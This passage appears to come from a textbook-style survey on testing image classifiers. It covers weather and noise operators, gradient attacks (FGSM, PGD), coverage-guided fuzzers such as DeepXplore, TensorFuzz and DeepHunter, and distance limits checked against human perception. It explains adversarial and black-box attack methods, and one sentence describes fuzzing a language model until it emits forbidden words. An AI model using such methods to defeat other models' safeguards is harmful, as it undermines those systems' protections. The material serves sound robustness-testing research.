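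A learned translator can change the content of a scene along with the weather, and it works reliably only on pictures like those it was trained on. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded generative edits from their driving tests partly for the second reason. They kept the simpler weather filters, but conceded that many of their changes are not naturalistic. Others rely more on generation. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), for example, edits scenes with diffusion models, which build images by gradually removing noise. Strictly speaking, DeepRoad also falls outside raw input manipulation, because it relies on a learned model of road scenes.

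### Operators and their artifacts

| Operator | Intended condition | Typical artifact | Risk to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian and shot noise | Low light | Independent grain in every pixel | Low, except for small or faint objects |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Bit errors | Isolated black and white dots | Low at a few per cent of pixels |
| Defocus and motion blur | Poor focus, moving camera | Equal blur at every distance | Moderate where fine detail matters |
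| JPEG compression | Compressed files | Block edges and ripples, as in real files | Low until very low quality |
| Brightness and contrast | Changing light | Clipped areas, grey blacks, unchanged shadows | Low until clipping hides the object |
| One rectangle | Blocked camera | Hard edges, flat colour or computed pattern | High if it covers the object |
| Many small dark patches | Dirt on the lens | Sharp squares instead of soft smudges | Low to moderate |
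| Translation | Moved camera or object | Empty strip, no change in perspective | Low for naming objects, high for steering |
| Rotation | Tilted camera | Empty corners, slight blur | Low at small angles, high for steering |
| Scaling | Nearer or farther object | Lost edges or empty border, slight blur | High at large factors |
| Shearing | Changed camera angle | Slanted objects, empty border | Moderate, high for steering |
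| Rain and fog filters | Bad weather | Drawn lines, fog that ignores distance | Low unless the road disappears |
| Learned weather translation | Bad weather | Possible flicker and altered objects | Moderate, and hard to spot automatically |

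## Searching for changes that make the network fail

A tester can add random noise to a photograph of a dog thousands of times without changing the network's answer. A search is more efficient because it uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one. If the tester has a copy of the network, the search can also calculate which pixels to change and in which direction.

### Following the gradient

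A loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, or weights, would alter the loss, and the training program changes the weights to reduce it. To attack a trained network, a program holds the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to work out how a small change in each pixel would alter the loss. The result is a list of slopes, one per pixel, called the gradient with respect to the input and written $\nabla_x L$. The program then changes the pixels to increase the loss.

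Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The sign is $+1$ where brightening a pixel would raise the loss and $-1$ where darkening it would. Every pixel therefore moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The method needs only one gradient calculation per image, whereas earlier researchers had used a slow optimisation procedure.

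Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest that an ordinary image file can record, to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. For MNIST digits they used a step of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people because the pixels are nearly all black or white. One network got 89.4% of these altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

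### A classifier with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values $a$ and $b$, and a classifier computes the score

$$s = 3a - 2b - 0.7.$$

The network outputs "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. For a seed with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the score is $1.8 - 0.8 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so the output is "dog".

The gradient of the score is $(3, -2)$, so darkening $a$ or brightening $b$ lowers the score. If FGSM does both by $\epsilon$, the score becomes $0.3 - 5\epsilon$, and the answer changes once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.06.

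Now suppose the tester may only darken both pixels equally, by $\delta$. Darkening $a$ lowers the score by $3\delta$, but darkening $b$ raises it by $2\delta$. The score becomes $0.3 - \delta$, so the answer changes only when $\delta$ exceeds 0.3. Darkening the whole picture looks more natural than changing neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, but the change must be five times as large to cause the same error. If the weights were 3 and −3, the two effects would cancel and no amount of darkening would change the answer.

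The gap between the effects of a computed change and a random one grows with the number of input values. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the worst change of $\epsilon$ per input value shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ mostly cancel, and if the weights are all the same size, the score typically shifts by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The computed change therefore shifts the score about 28 times as much as a random one on a 784-pixel MNIST digit, and about 388 times as much on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

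For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst possible change of a given size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and a step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. A single step also succeeds against deep networks, which fits this explanation because the step would often fail if the slopes changed much along the way.

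### From one step to many

In a deep network, the gradient changes somewhat as the image changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that makes the network fail. It also describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within the same limit.

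Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this procedure under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of one step and $\Pi$ is the projection. If a step moves a pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its value in the seed, the projection returns it to the nearest permitted value. Gradient ascent can end at a low local maximum, so PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the search from other points.

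Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. (CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.) The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses for each image were close together, but the final perturbations were about as far apart as randomly chosen points. Each image could therefore be changed in many different ways that were about equally harmful.

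Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other method relying only on gradients will find much worse changes than PGD does. They acknowledge that isolated, much worse changes may exist. So if PGD fails to change an answer, that is good evidence that similar searches would also fail, but it doesn't prove that every change within the limit would leave the answer the same.

### DeepXplore: making networks disagree

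FGSM and PGD normally need the correct label to calculate the loss. DeepXplore does not, because it looks for disagreements between several networks.

The tool starts with an unlabelled seed that all the networks assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network, $j$, at random and tries to make that network abandon the class while the others keep it. The quantity it tries to increase is

$$obj_1(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c],$$

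where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$. A larger $\lambda_1$ puts more emphasis on changing network $j$'s answer and less on preserving the others'.

DeepXplore also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive. Each layer of a network consists of neurons, small units that combine numbers from the previous layer into one output. The tool picks a neuron $n$ that no test has yet activated and adds its output $f_n(x)$ to the objective:

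$$obj(x) = obj_1(x) + \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

The tool then calculates the gradient $G$ of this sum with respect to the pixels and modifies $G$ to obey the chosen image rule. It adds a multiple of the result to the picture and runs all the networks again. If network $j$ now disagrees with the others, the tool saves the picture and updates its record of activated neurons. Otherwise it repeats the process.

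The image rule can discard most of the information in the gradient. If network $j$ is the two-pixel classifier and we ignore the other terms, the gradient for lowering its score is $G = (-3, 2)$. Following it would darken $a$ and brighten $b$. The lighting rule uses only the average of $G$, which is −0.5, so it darkens both pixels. DeepXplore therefore needs a change of more than 0.3, whereas following the full gradient would need just over 0.06.

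Pei and colleagues gave the tool 2,000 seeds for each of 15 networks. Nearly every seed led to a disagreement for the ImageNet classifiers. The three MNIST networks gave between 827 and 1,968 disagreements, and the three driving networks gave between 1,720 and 1,930. Among the malware detectors, the three for PDF files gave between 789 and 1,253 disagreements, and the three for Android apps gave 2,000 each.

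For Android apps, the tool could only add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's permissions and components. It could not remove entries or change the program code. A malicious app altered in this way should still be malicious, so its correct label is less doubtful than that of a heavily darkened photograph.

On average, DeepXplore needed about a second on a laptop to find a failure, but the time depended heavily on the step size. On ImageNet, it found the first disagreement in 1.1 seconds with a step size of 10 and in 9.3 seconds with a step size of 0.01.

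DeepXplore needs networks that differ enough to disagree. Pei and colleagues compared an MNIST network with variants trained on slightly different data. The tool found no disagreement within 1,000 rounds when the training sets differed by one image, but found one after 257 rounds on average when they differed by 10,000. It also can't detect a mistake that all the networks make, and they may well share one if they learned the same shortcut from the same photographs.

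### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run. This is almost useless for a neural network, which runs the same lines of code for nearly every input. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead: the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. For a set of neurons $N$, a set of test inputs $T$ and a threshold $t$,

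$$NCov(T) = \frac{\left|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\; out(n, x) > t\}\right|}{|N|},$$

where $out(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $\exists$ means "there is at least one". The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has the symbol for "for all" instead. That must be a slip, because under that definition adding a test could never raise coverage, and in their experiments Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it.

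If a network has eight neurons and a picture of a red car activates five, coverage is 62.5%. A second picture that activates two of the other three raises it to 87.5%. In a comparison with a threshold of 0.75, ten random images exercised every line of each network's code but activated at most 34% of its neurons.

To explain why coverage matters, Pei and colleagues describe a network with one neuron that responds to noses and another to red. If the network mistakes a clown's face for a red car, ordinary tests may never reveal the error, because few pictures contain a red nose. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. An ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons, and activating them together in one picture would then add no coverage.

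Pei and colleagues tested the neuron term by running DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with $\lambda_2 = 1$ and with $\lambda_2 = 0$, three times each. Including the term raised coverage by a little over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. It also raised their measure of diversity, the average distance between each altered image and its seed, by 7% to 30%. But a set of digits would score well on this measure even if the tool had darkened them all heavily in the same way, so the experiment shows that the changes became larger, but not that the failures became more varied.

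### DLFuzz: one network and its nearest alternatives

DLFuzz, the tool that altered the handwritten 9, needs only one network. Its objective is

$$obj = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i,$$

where $c$ is the network's confidence in its original answer, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are its confidences in the next most likely labels, and $n_1$ to $n_m$ are the outputs of neurons that the tool wants to activate. By default it uses four alternative labels and ten neurons. Raising the scores of the closest alternatives steers the image towards nearby decision boundaries, which are usually the easiest to cross.

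The tool also queues any altered image that raises neuron coverage and is still very close to the seed, then uses it as a starting point for further changes. One seed can therefore produce several failures.

DLFuzz can choose the neurons that earlier tests activated most often, those that they activated least often, those with the largest weights, or those whose outputs are closest to the threshold. Guo and colleagues compared these four strategies on two networks and found that all gave similar coverage. Since the first two strategies are opposites, the choice of neurons probably made little difference.

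In tests on six networks, using 20 images for each, DLFuzz produced between 135% and 585% more failures than DeepXplore, with perturbations 80% to 97% smaller. It also took about 20% less time per failure on average. It was slower only on ResNet-50, where choosing among some 94,000 neurons raised its time per failure to 16.7 seconds, compared with 10.5 for DeepXplore.

These percentages overstate DLFuzz's advantage. On one MNIST network, DeepXplore found 20 failures and DLFuzz found 47. But DeepXplore had 20 seeds and stops working on a seed once it finds a disagreement, so it had apparently succeeded on every one. DLFuzz found more failures by altering the same seeds repeatedly. The difference in the size of the changes may also be due largely to each tool's rules for altering images. DLFuzz can change each pixel independently, while DeepXplore's lighting rule, if Guo and colleagues used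 it, requires all pixels to change together.

### Fuzzing: keeping the changes that lead somewhere new

Some faults have no useful gradient. One example is NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. An output is either NaN or it isn't, so there is no gradual change towards NaN for a gradient to measure.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapts coverage-guided fuzzing, which had already found many serious bugs in ordinary software. The tool keeps a corpus of inputs, which at first contains only the seeds. It picks an input from the corpus, adds random noise and runs the network. If the result shows the fault, the tool saves the altered input as a failure. If the altered input puts the network into a new state, the tool adds it to the corpus and can alter it again later, so changes that produce new states accumulate.

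Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz records the outputs of a whole layer, often the last or the one before it, as a point in space. An input counts as new if its point is farther than a set distance from every point recorded so far. In practice, the tool uses a fast approximate search for the nearest point. Odena and Goodfellow chose this measure over neuron coverage because a few inputs can cover nearly all the neurons. They cite a finding that 25 random images did so in an MNIST classifier, after which hardly any input could count as new.

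To test TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula for the loss. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST made it produce NaN. TensorFuzz found an input that did in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Because Odena and Goodfellow planted the bug, the result is little evidence of how often such bugs occur, but it does show that guided search can find a fault that random search misses. The test also avoids the oracle problem, since NaN is never a correct answer.

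A second experiment compared a classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy that used 16-bit numbers. Developers often shorten numbers like this, which is called quantisation, so that a network will run on a phone. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, and for 70% of the images that Odena and Goodfellow tried, it found an altered version on which the two classifiers disagreed. Random search found no disagreements with the same number of attempts.

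They also fuzzed a small language model by adding, deleting and replacing characters in its opening text. In 24 hours, the tool made the model produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search made it produce one. Each method was run only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### DeepHunter: many images at once

DeepHunter applies the same idea to batches of images, because a network can process a whole batch almost as quickly as one image. The tool picks a batch from its pool, alters some of the images several times each, and runs the network on the results. Any image that changes the network's answer goes into the set of failures. If the remaining images increase coverage, they join the pool as a new batch.

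The tool is more likely to pick batches that it has used less often, although every batch has some minimum chance of being picked. Within a batch, it tries more changes on images that it has changed little so far, since they can be changed further before reaching its limits on distortion.

Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on seven networks with six measures of coverage, for 24 hours in each case. With neuron coverage, it found 19,500 failures in total. With a finer measure, which divides each neuron's range into sections and counts how many the tests have reached, it found 34,600. With the other four measures, which concentrate on unusually high or low outputs, it found between 49,000 and 54,200.

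On ResNet-20, the runs guided by neuron coverage found no failures, while those guided by each of the other measures found at least 6,100. After 24 batches, no altered image activated a new neuron, so no more images could join the pool. From then on, DeepHunter could only make single changes to images already in the pool, and a single mild change was never enough to change the network's answer. With a finer measure, altered images kept entering the pool, and DeepHunter could alter them again. Xie and colleagues did not compare any of the measures with an unguided search, so their results rank the measures but don't show how much coverage guidance helps.

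### Choosing the next change more carefully

TensorFuzz and DeepHunter choose each change at random and use coverage only to decide which altered inputs to keep. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) also uses coverage to choose the changes. It treats the search as a game in which one player picks a region of the image and the other picks a change for it, such as a blur or a shift in brightness. The reward is the gain in coverage, and the game ends when the image has moved too far from the seed.

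The tool plays with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. The possible choices form a tree, and the tool decides which branch to explore by comparing the values of

$$v + e\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}.$$

Here $v$ is the value of the branch so far, $n$ is the number of times the tool has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the point where it branches off, and $e$ sets the balance between the two terms. Branches with good results have a high $v$, and rarely tried branches have a large second term. Demir and colleagues report higher coverage than earlier fuzzers achieved.

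Another approach replaces coverage with the loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, argue that test images are most useful for improving a network when their loss is as high as possible within the permitted distance. They cannot simply compare losses between seeds, because some seeds are much easier to turn into failures than others. They therefore calculate how close each altered image $x^t$ is to the worst point near its own seed $x_0$. If each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$, and $g$ is the gradient at $x^t$, the measure is

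$$c(x^t) = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x^t - x_0,\; g\rangle.$$

The first term is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. The second multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds up the results. In the two-pixel example, let the loss be the negative of the score, so that $g = (-3, 2)$, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.06. At the seed, $c = 0.06 \times 5 = 0.3$. After the full FGSM step, the second term is also 0.3, so $c = 0$ and no allowed change can raise the loss further. If the tester darkens both pixels by 0.06 instead, $c$ is 0.24, so the image is still far from the worst case. In a deep network, a value of zero is less conclusive because $c$ is also zero wherever the loss is flat, even if the loss is low there.

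### When only the answers are available

DeepHunter and DeepSmartFuzzer don't need gradients, but they read the outputs of neurons inside the network. A tester who accesses a network through an online service may see only its final answers or scores. Demir and colleagues list three kinds of attack for this black-box setting.

One method is transfer, in which the tester trains a substitute network, computes a harmful change for it and tries the altered image on the target. This often works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, networks with different structures and training sets frequently misclassify the same altered images. Transfer is still weaker than using the target's own gradient. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist PGD, and their best MNIST network kept more than 95% accuracy against transferred and other black-box attacks, compared with about 89% against the strongest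 direct attacks. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 64% and 46%.

A tester who can see the scores can also estimate the gradient. In the two-pixel example, raising $a$ by 0.01 gives a score of 0.33 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.27. The tester can divide the difference by 0.02 to get the slope, 3, without knowing the formula. Estimating the gradient one value at a time takes two runs of the network per value, or 1,568 runs for an MNIST digit and about 301,000 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. The third option, local search, tries small changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to failure.

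### Batch fuzzing in 2026

Recent work has made fuzzing much faster. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that most fuzzers process one input at a time, a practice inherited from ordinary software testing. TensorFuzz runs the network on batches, but it still alters the images and checks coverage in slower code outside the graphics processor. Zhang and Sui moved the entire fuzzing loop onto the graphics processor, so that every stage handles the whole batch at once.

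Each item in a batch consists of a seed, a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and the requirement that the network's answer stay correct. In each round the tool picks one kind of change for the whole batch. It uses a gradient method (FGSM or PGD) 50% of the time, adds random noise 30% of the time, and moves each pixel a fixed distance up or down at random the other 20%. It then returns any pixel outside its limits to the nearest permitted value. The tool puts images that cause an error or activate a new neuron back into the corpus and picks them more often in later rounds, counting an error ten times as much as new coverage.

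The step size depends on how much each pixel is allowed to change. With a scale factor of 0.1, for example, one step covers a tenth of the permitted range. The tool can use a single step size based on the average range or a separate one for each pixel.

Zhang and Sui compared the version with separate step sizes with their own one-at-a-time fuzzer:

| Benchmark | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batched | Errors, one at a time | Errors, batched |
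|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficSigns | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The batched version was up to 40 times as fast. It found about four times as many errors on two benchmarks but only 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet, even though it had 60 seconds for each batch while the slower version had 60 seconds for each seed. Nearly all of the improvement came from batching. Using separate step sizes instead of a single one increased the number of errors found by only 2% to 9%.

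Zhang and Sui also report that the batched version found its first error within 1.2 seconds, while the other needed just over 60 on every benchmark. They attribute the delay to slow processing. But each seed was allotted 60 seconds, so the slower program may have recorded its errors only when that time ran out.

The number of errors is a poor guide to how many weaknesses a tool has found. The TrafficSigns benchmark has at most 45 seeds, so 75,208 errors mean an average of more than 1,600 altered copies of each. Pei and colleagues warned in 2017 that a tester can produce any number of failures with the same cause by slightly changing an input that already makes the network fail. Larger batches also left less time for each seed. On CIFAR-100, batches of 10 produced more errors per seed than batches of 99.

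### Why the search leaves natural images behind

Gradient searches, and to a lesser extent fuzzers, tend to produce unnatural images, mainly because their objectives reward failure without rewarding realism. FGSM picks the direction of change for each pixel separately, so it may brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour. In real scenes, a shadow or a cloud usually changes neighbouring pixels together.

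A search that goes wherever errors are easiest to reach will usually end at images unlike those in the training set. Training corrects the network's mistakes on the kinds of images in that set, so a well-trained network makes relatively few errors on similar ones. Training has much less influence on how the network responds to other combinations of pixel values, and there are vastly more of those. Goodfellow and colleagues compare such a network to a Potemkin village, a false front that looks convincing only from the expected viewpoint.

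One of their experiments shows how rarely random changes cause these errors. They trained a network on MNIST digits, randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at every pixel, and then tested it on FGSM images with the same step size. It got 86.2% of them wrong, barely better than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. A network trained on FGSM images got only 17.9% wrong. Random noise did so little to help because it almost never combines the pixel changes in a harmful way.

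Rewarding neuron coverage can make the altered images even stranger. A neuron that stays inactive on thousands of ordinary pictures may respond only to something strange, and DeepXplore and DLFuzz deliberately alter images to activate such neurons. The stopping rule also contributes, since the seeds that the network handles best are changed the most before the network fails or the image reaches a limit. Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off in which larger changes find more failures, but more of those failures are meaningless.

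Restricting the search to natural changes, as DeepXplore's lighting rule does, does not guarantee that the changes are small. In the two-pixel example, dimming the picture changes the answer only after $a$ has fallen from 0.6 to below 0.3 and $b$ from 0.4 to below 0.1, which means $a$ has lost more than half its brightness and $b$ more than three quarters.

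## Limiting how far an input may be changed

A search that aims only to make the network fail can turn an image of a digit into noise or into a different digit. Testers therefore limit how far an altered input may be from its seed, hoping that the seed's label is still correct for every input within the limit. This requires a measure of distance, and the usual measures compare pixel values regardless of what the image shows.

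### Three distances and a handwritten digit

Let $\delta_i$ be the change in pixel $i$. The three common distances are

$$L_0 = |\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

$L_0$ counts the changed pixels. $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points in space. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, which FGSM and PGD keep below $\epsilon$.

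Take a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and change it in three ways:

| Change | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | Does it still read the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Turn eight black pixels white | 8 | 2.8 | 1 | Depends on which eight |
| Move a stroke 20 pixels tall sideways by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | Yes |

The first $L_2$ value is $\sqrt{784 \times 0.1^2}$, ignoring clipping, and the second is $\sqrt{8}$. Moving the stroke turns 20 pixels white on one side and 20 black on the other, which gives an $L_2$ value of $\sqrt{40}$.

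An $L_2$ limit of 3 would accept the brightening and the eight white pixels but reject the moved stroke. Eight white pixels in the right place can turn a 5 into a 6 by closing its lower curve, while a reader would hardly notice the moved stroke. An $L_0$ limit of 10 is worse, since it accepts only the white pixels, the one change that might alter the label. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 accepts only the brightening. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about photographs, where a slight rotation produces a large distance and the loss of a few important edges produces a small one.

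*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how often changes within the limits researchers use alter the label people give an image. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied some of the differences into the original. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

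When the program tried to change as few pixels as possible, it changed the label of 55 of the 100 digits, altering about 26 pixels on average. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, it succeeded with 21 digits, and at 0.4 with 37. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, and 88% of those got a new label. This rate is less surprising given that the limit lets a black pixel rise to 0.4 and a white one fall to 0.6, which leaves only a fifth of the original contrast. A limit of 0.5 would allow any black-and-white digit to be turned into a uniform grey image.

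These results undermine a guarantee from another group, which had proved that its network would keep the correct MNIST label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the handmade digits, the network's labels matched people's only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the old label. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the old label is still correct. A tester who made the same assumption would pass this network and fail one that labeled the new digits correctly.

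Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance formula that solves this problem is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example and copying its label. In practice, a tester has to settle for a limit that works for particular changes and a particular collection of pictures.

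### Small steps add up

Limiting the size of each step does not limit the total change. If a tool may change a pixel by 0.05 per step, 20 steps in the same direction can turn a black pixel white. PGD avoids this because its projection step limits the distance from the seed. Fuzzers also need to measure from the seed, because they alter images that they have already altered. If a fuzzer compares each new image only with its immediate parent, it ignores the changes made in earlier generations, and the total can exceed the limit.

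DLFuzz measures distance from the original image, but it uses its limit of 0.02 only to decide whether to queue an altered image for further changes. An image that changes the network's answer is added to the set of failures whatever its distance. Guo and colleagues report average distances of 0.281 and 0.267 for two MNIST networks, more than 13 times the limit, and between 0.010 and 0.017 for the three ImageNet networks. They take their distance calculation from an earlier paper and don't print the formula, so these figures are not comparable with the $L_2$ values in the table above. The small number of rounds, three by default for each queued image, probably does more than the 0.02 limit to keep the failures close to their seeds.

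### DeepHunter's rule

In DeepHunter, Xie and colleagues divide the tool's eight changes into two groups. The tool may apply pixel-value changes (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) repeatedly, but an image may undergo only one affine change (translation, scaling, shearing or rotation) in its whole history. Without that restriction, 18 rotations of 10 degrees would turn a 6 into a 9.

The tool does not measure whether the single affine change preserves the label. It assumes so, provided that the tester has chosen sensible ranges for the settings. For pixel-value changes, it compares the new image with a reference image and accepts it if

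$$\begin{cases} L_\infty \le 255 & \text{when } L_0 < \alpha N, \\ L_\infty < 255\,\beta & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, values run from 0 to 255, and the tester picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Since no pixel can change by more than 255, the first line places no restriction on size. A few pixels may change completely, or many may change a little. If a change fails the test, the tool tries another at random, up to a set number of attempts, and then returns the image as it was.

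If a tester sets $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for MNIST, DeepHunter may give up to 31 pixels any value, or change all 784 by less than 51 levels each. The 31-pixel limit is above the 26 pixels that, on average, were enough to give a digit a new label in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues. Random noise will seldom change the right pixels, so DeepHunter itself may rarely change a digit's label this way, but a gradient search under the same rule might do so often.

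The reference image is the seed until an affine change occurs. After a rotation, the pixels no longer line up with those of the seed, so the tool needs a rotated reference. Xie and colleagues define this reference as the image just after the rotation, including any noise or blur from earlier steps, but their algorithm rotates the untouched seed instead. Under the definition, a tool could use up the whole limit before the rotation and then use it again afterwards, whereas the algorithm keeps counting the earlier changes.

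### Distances modelled on perception

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether any pixel distance matches what people notice. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. Some trials contained a sudden, obvious change to check that participants were paying attention, and only 42 of the 68 passed all of these trials.

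In the macaw picture, where colour values range from 0 to 255, people noticed noise computed with PGD at a median $L_2$ distance of about 1,049. They noticed an equal-sized change to every colour value only at about 4,402. Spread over the picture's 268,203 values, these distances are roughly 2 levels per value for the PGD noise and 8.5 for the equal-sized change.

$L_0$, $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and similar formulas do not depend on where the changed pixels are, so they can be poor measures of how noticeable a change is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture by equal amounts, either at scattered points or around the cat's eyes. All these formulas give both versions the same distance, but people noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37 levels and the scattered one at 62.

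The structural similarity index (SSIM) does take some account of location. It compares small windows of the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average brightness of the window in each image, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows contain the same pattern. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 for identical images.

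In a mid-grey window, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers SSIM only to about 0.98, since the pattern is unchanged. In a black window, with the usual $c_1 = 0.0001$, raising the average from 0 to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.01. MNIST digits are mostly black background, so brightening one by 0.1 gives a very low SSIM score even though the digit remains easy to read. SSIM also did not match the participants' judgements in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

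Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the images inside a trained classifier. The program runs both through the network and records the outputs of several layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes the distance as a weighted sum of squared differences, which in slightly different notation is

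$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \sum_j w_{lj}\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F_{lj}(x),\, F_{lj}(x')\big),$$

where $F_{lj}$ is the $j$-th feature map of layer $l$ after normalisation, and MSE is the mean squared error over all positions. The weights $w_{lj}$ come from training on people's judgements of which images look alike. *AEROBLADE* (2024), for instance, mainly uses five layers of the classifier VGG16.

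*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, found that deep features matched human judgements much better than SSIM did, whichever network they came from. But LPIPS also has the weaknesses of the networks it uses. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes a search that finds changes of at most 0.05 per pixel that produce a large LPIPS distance. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), imperceptible changes often reversed which of two images a metric ranked as closer to a third, without changing people's opinion.

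In both cases the metric exaggerated a tiny change, which would only make a tester discard usable images. Giving a low score to a change that alters the correct label would do more harm. A tester who runs a gradient search within an LPIPS limit has little protection against this error, because the search can exploit any flaw in the metric as well as in the network under test.

### Limits from experiments on human vision

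Another approach is to ask people directly. Their answers depend on whether they are asked if they notice a change or if they can still recognise the object.

People notice quite small changes. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each looked at 50 bird photographs, one at a time, and judged whether each had been altered. They identified most of the photographs altered by 4/255 per pixel, and over 80% of those altered by 8/255, a common limit in research on adversarial examples. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered faces side by side, and picked out the altered one 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% of the time at 16/255. The two studies used different noise, pictures and instructions, so it is not surprising that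 their results at 8/255 differ, but neither result supports treating changes of that size as invisible.

In functional testing, an input can be changed up to the point where people begin to misread the picture. An attacker may need a change that people can't see, but requiring this in functional testing would rule out most of the conditions worth testing. For example, drivers can see fog and still see the car ahead.

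Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set out to measure that point. The same setting can affect two pictures very differently, as when extra brightness reveals an object in a dark photograph but washes it out in a bright one. They therefore measure the effect on the picture:

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x').$$

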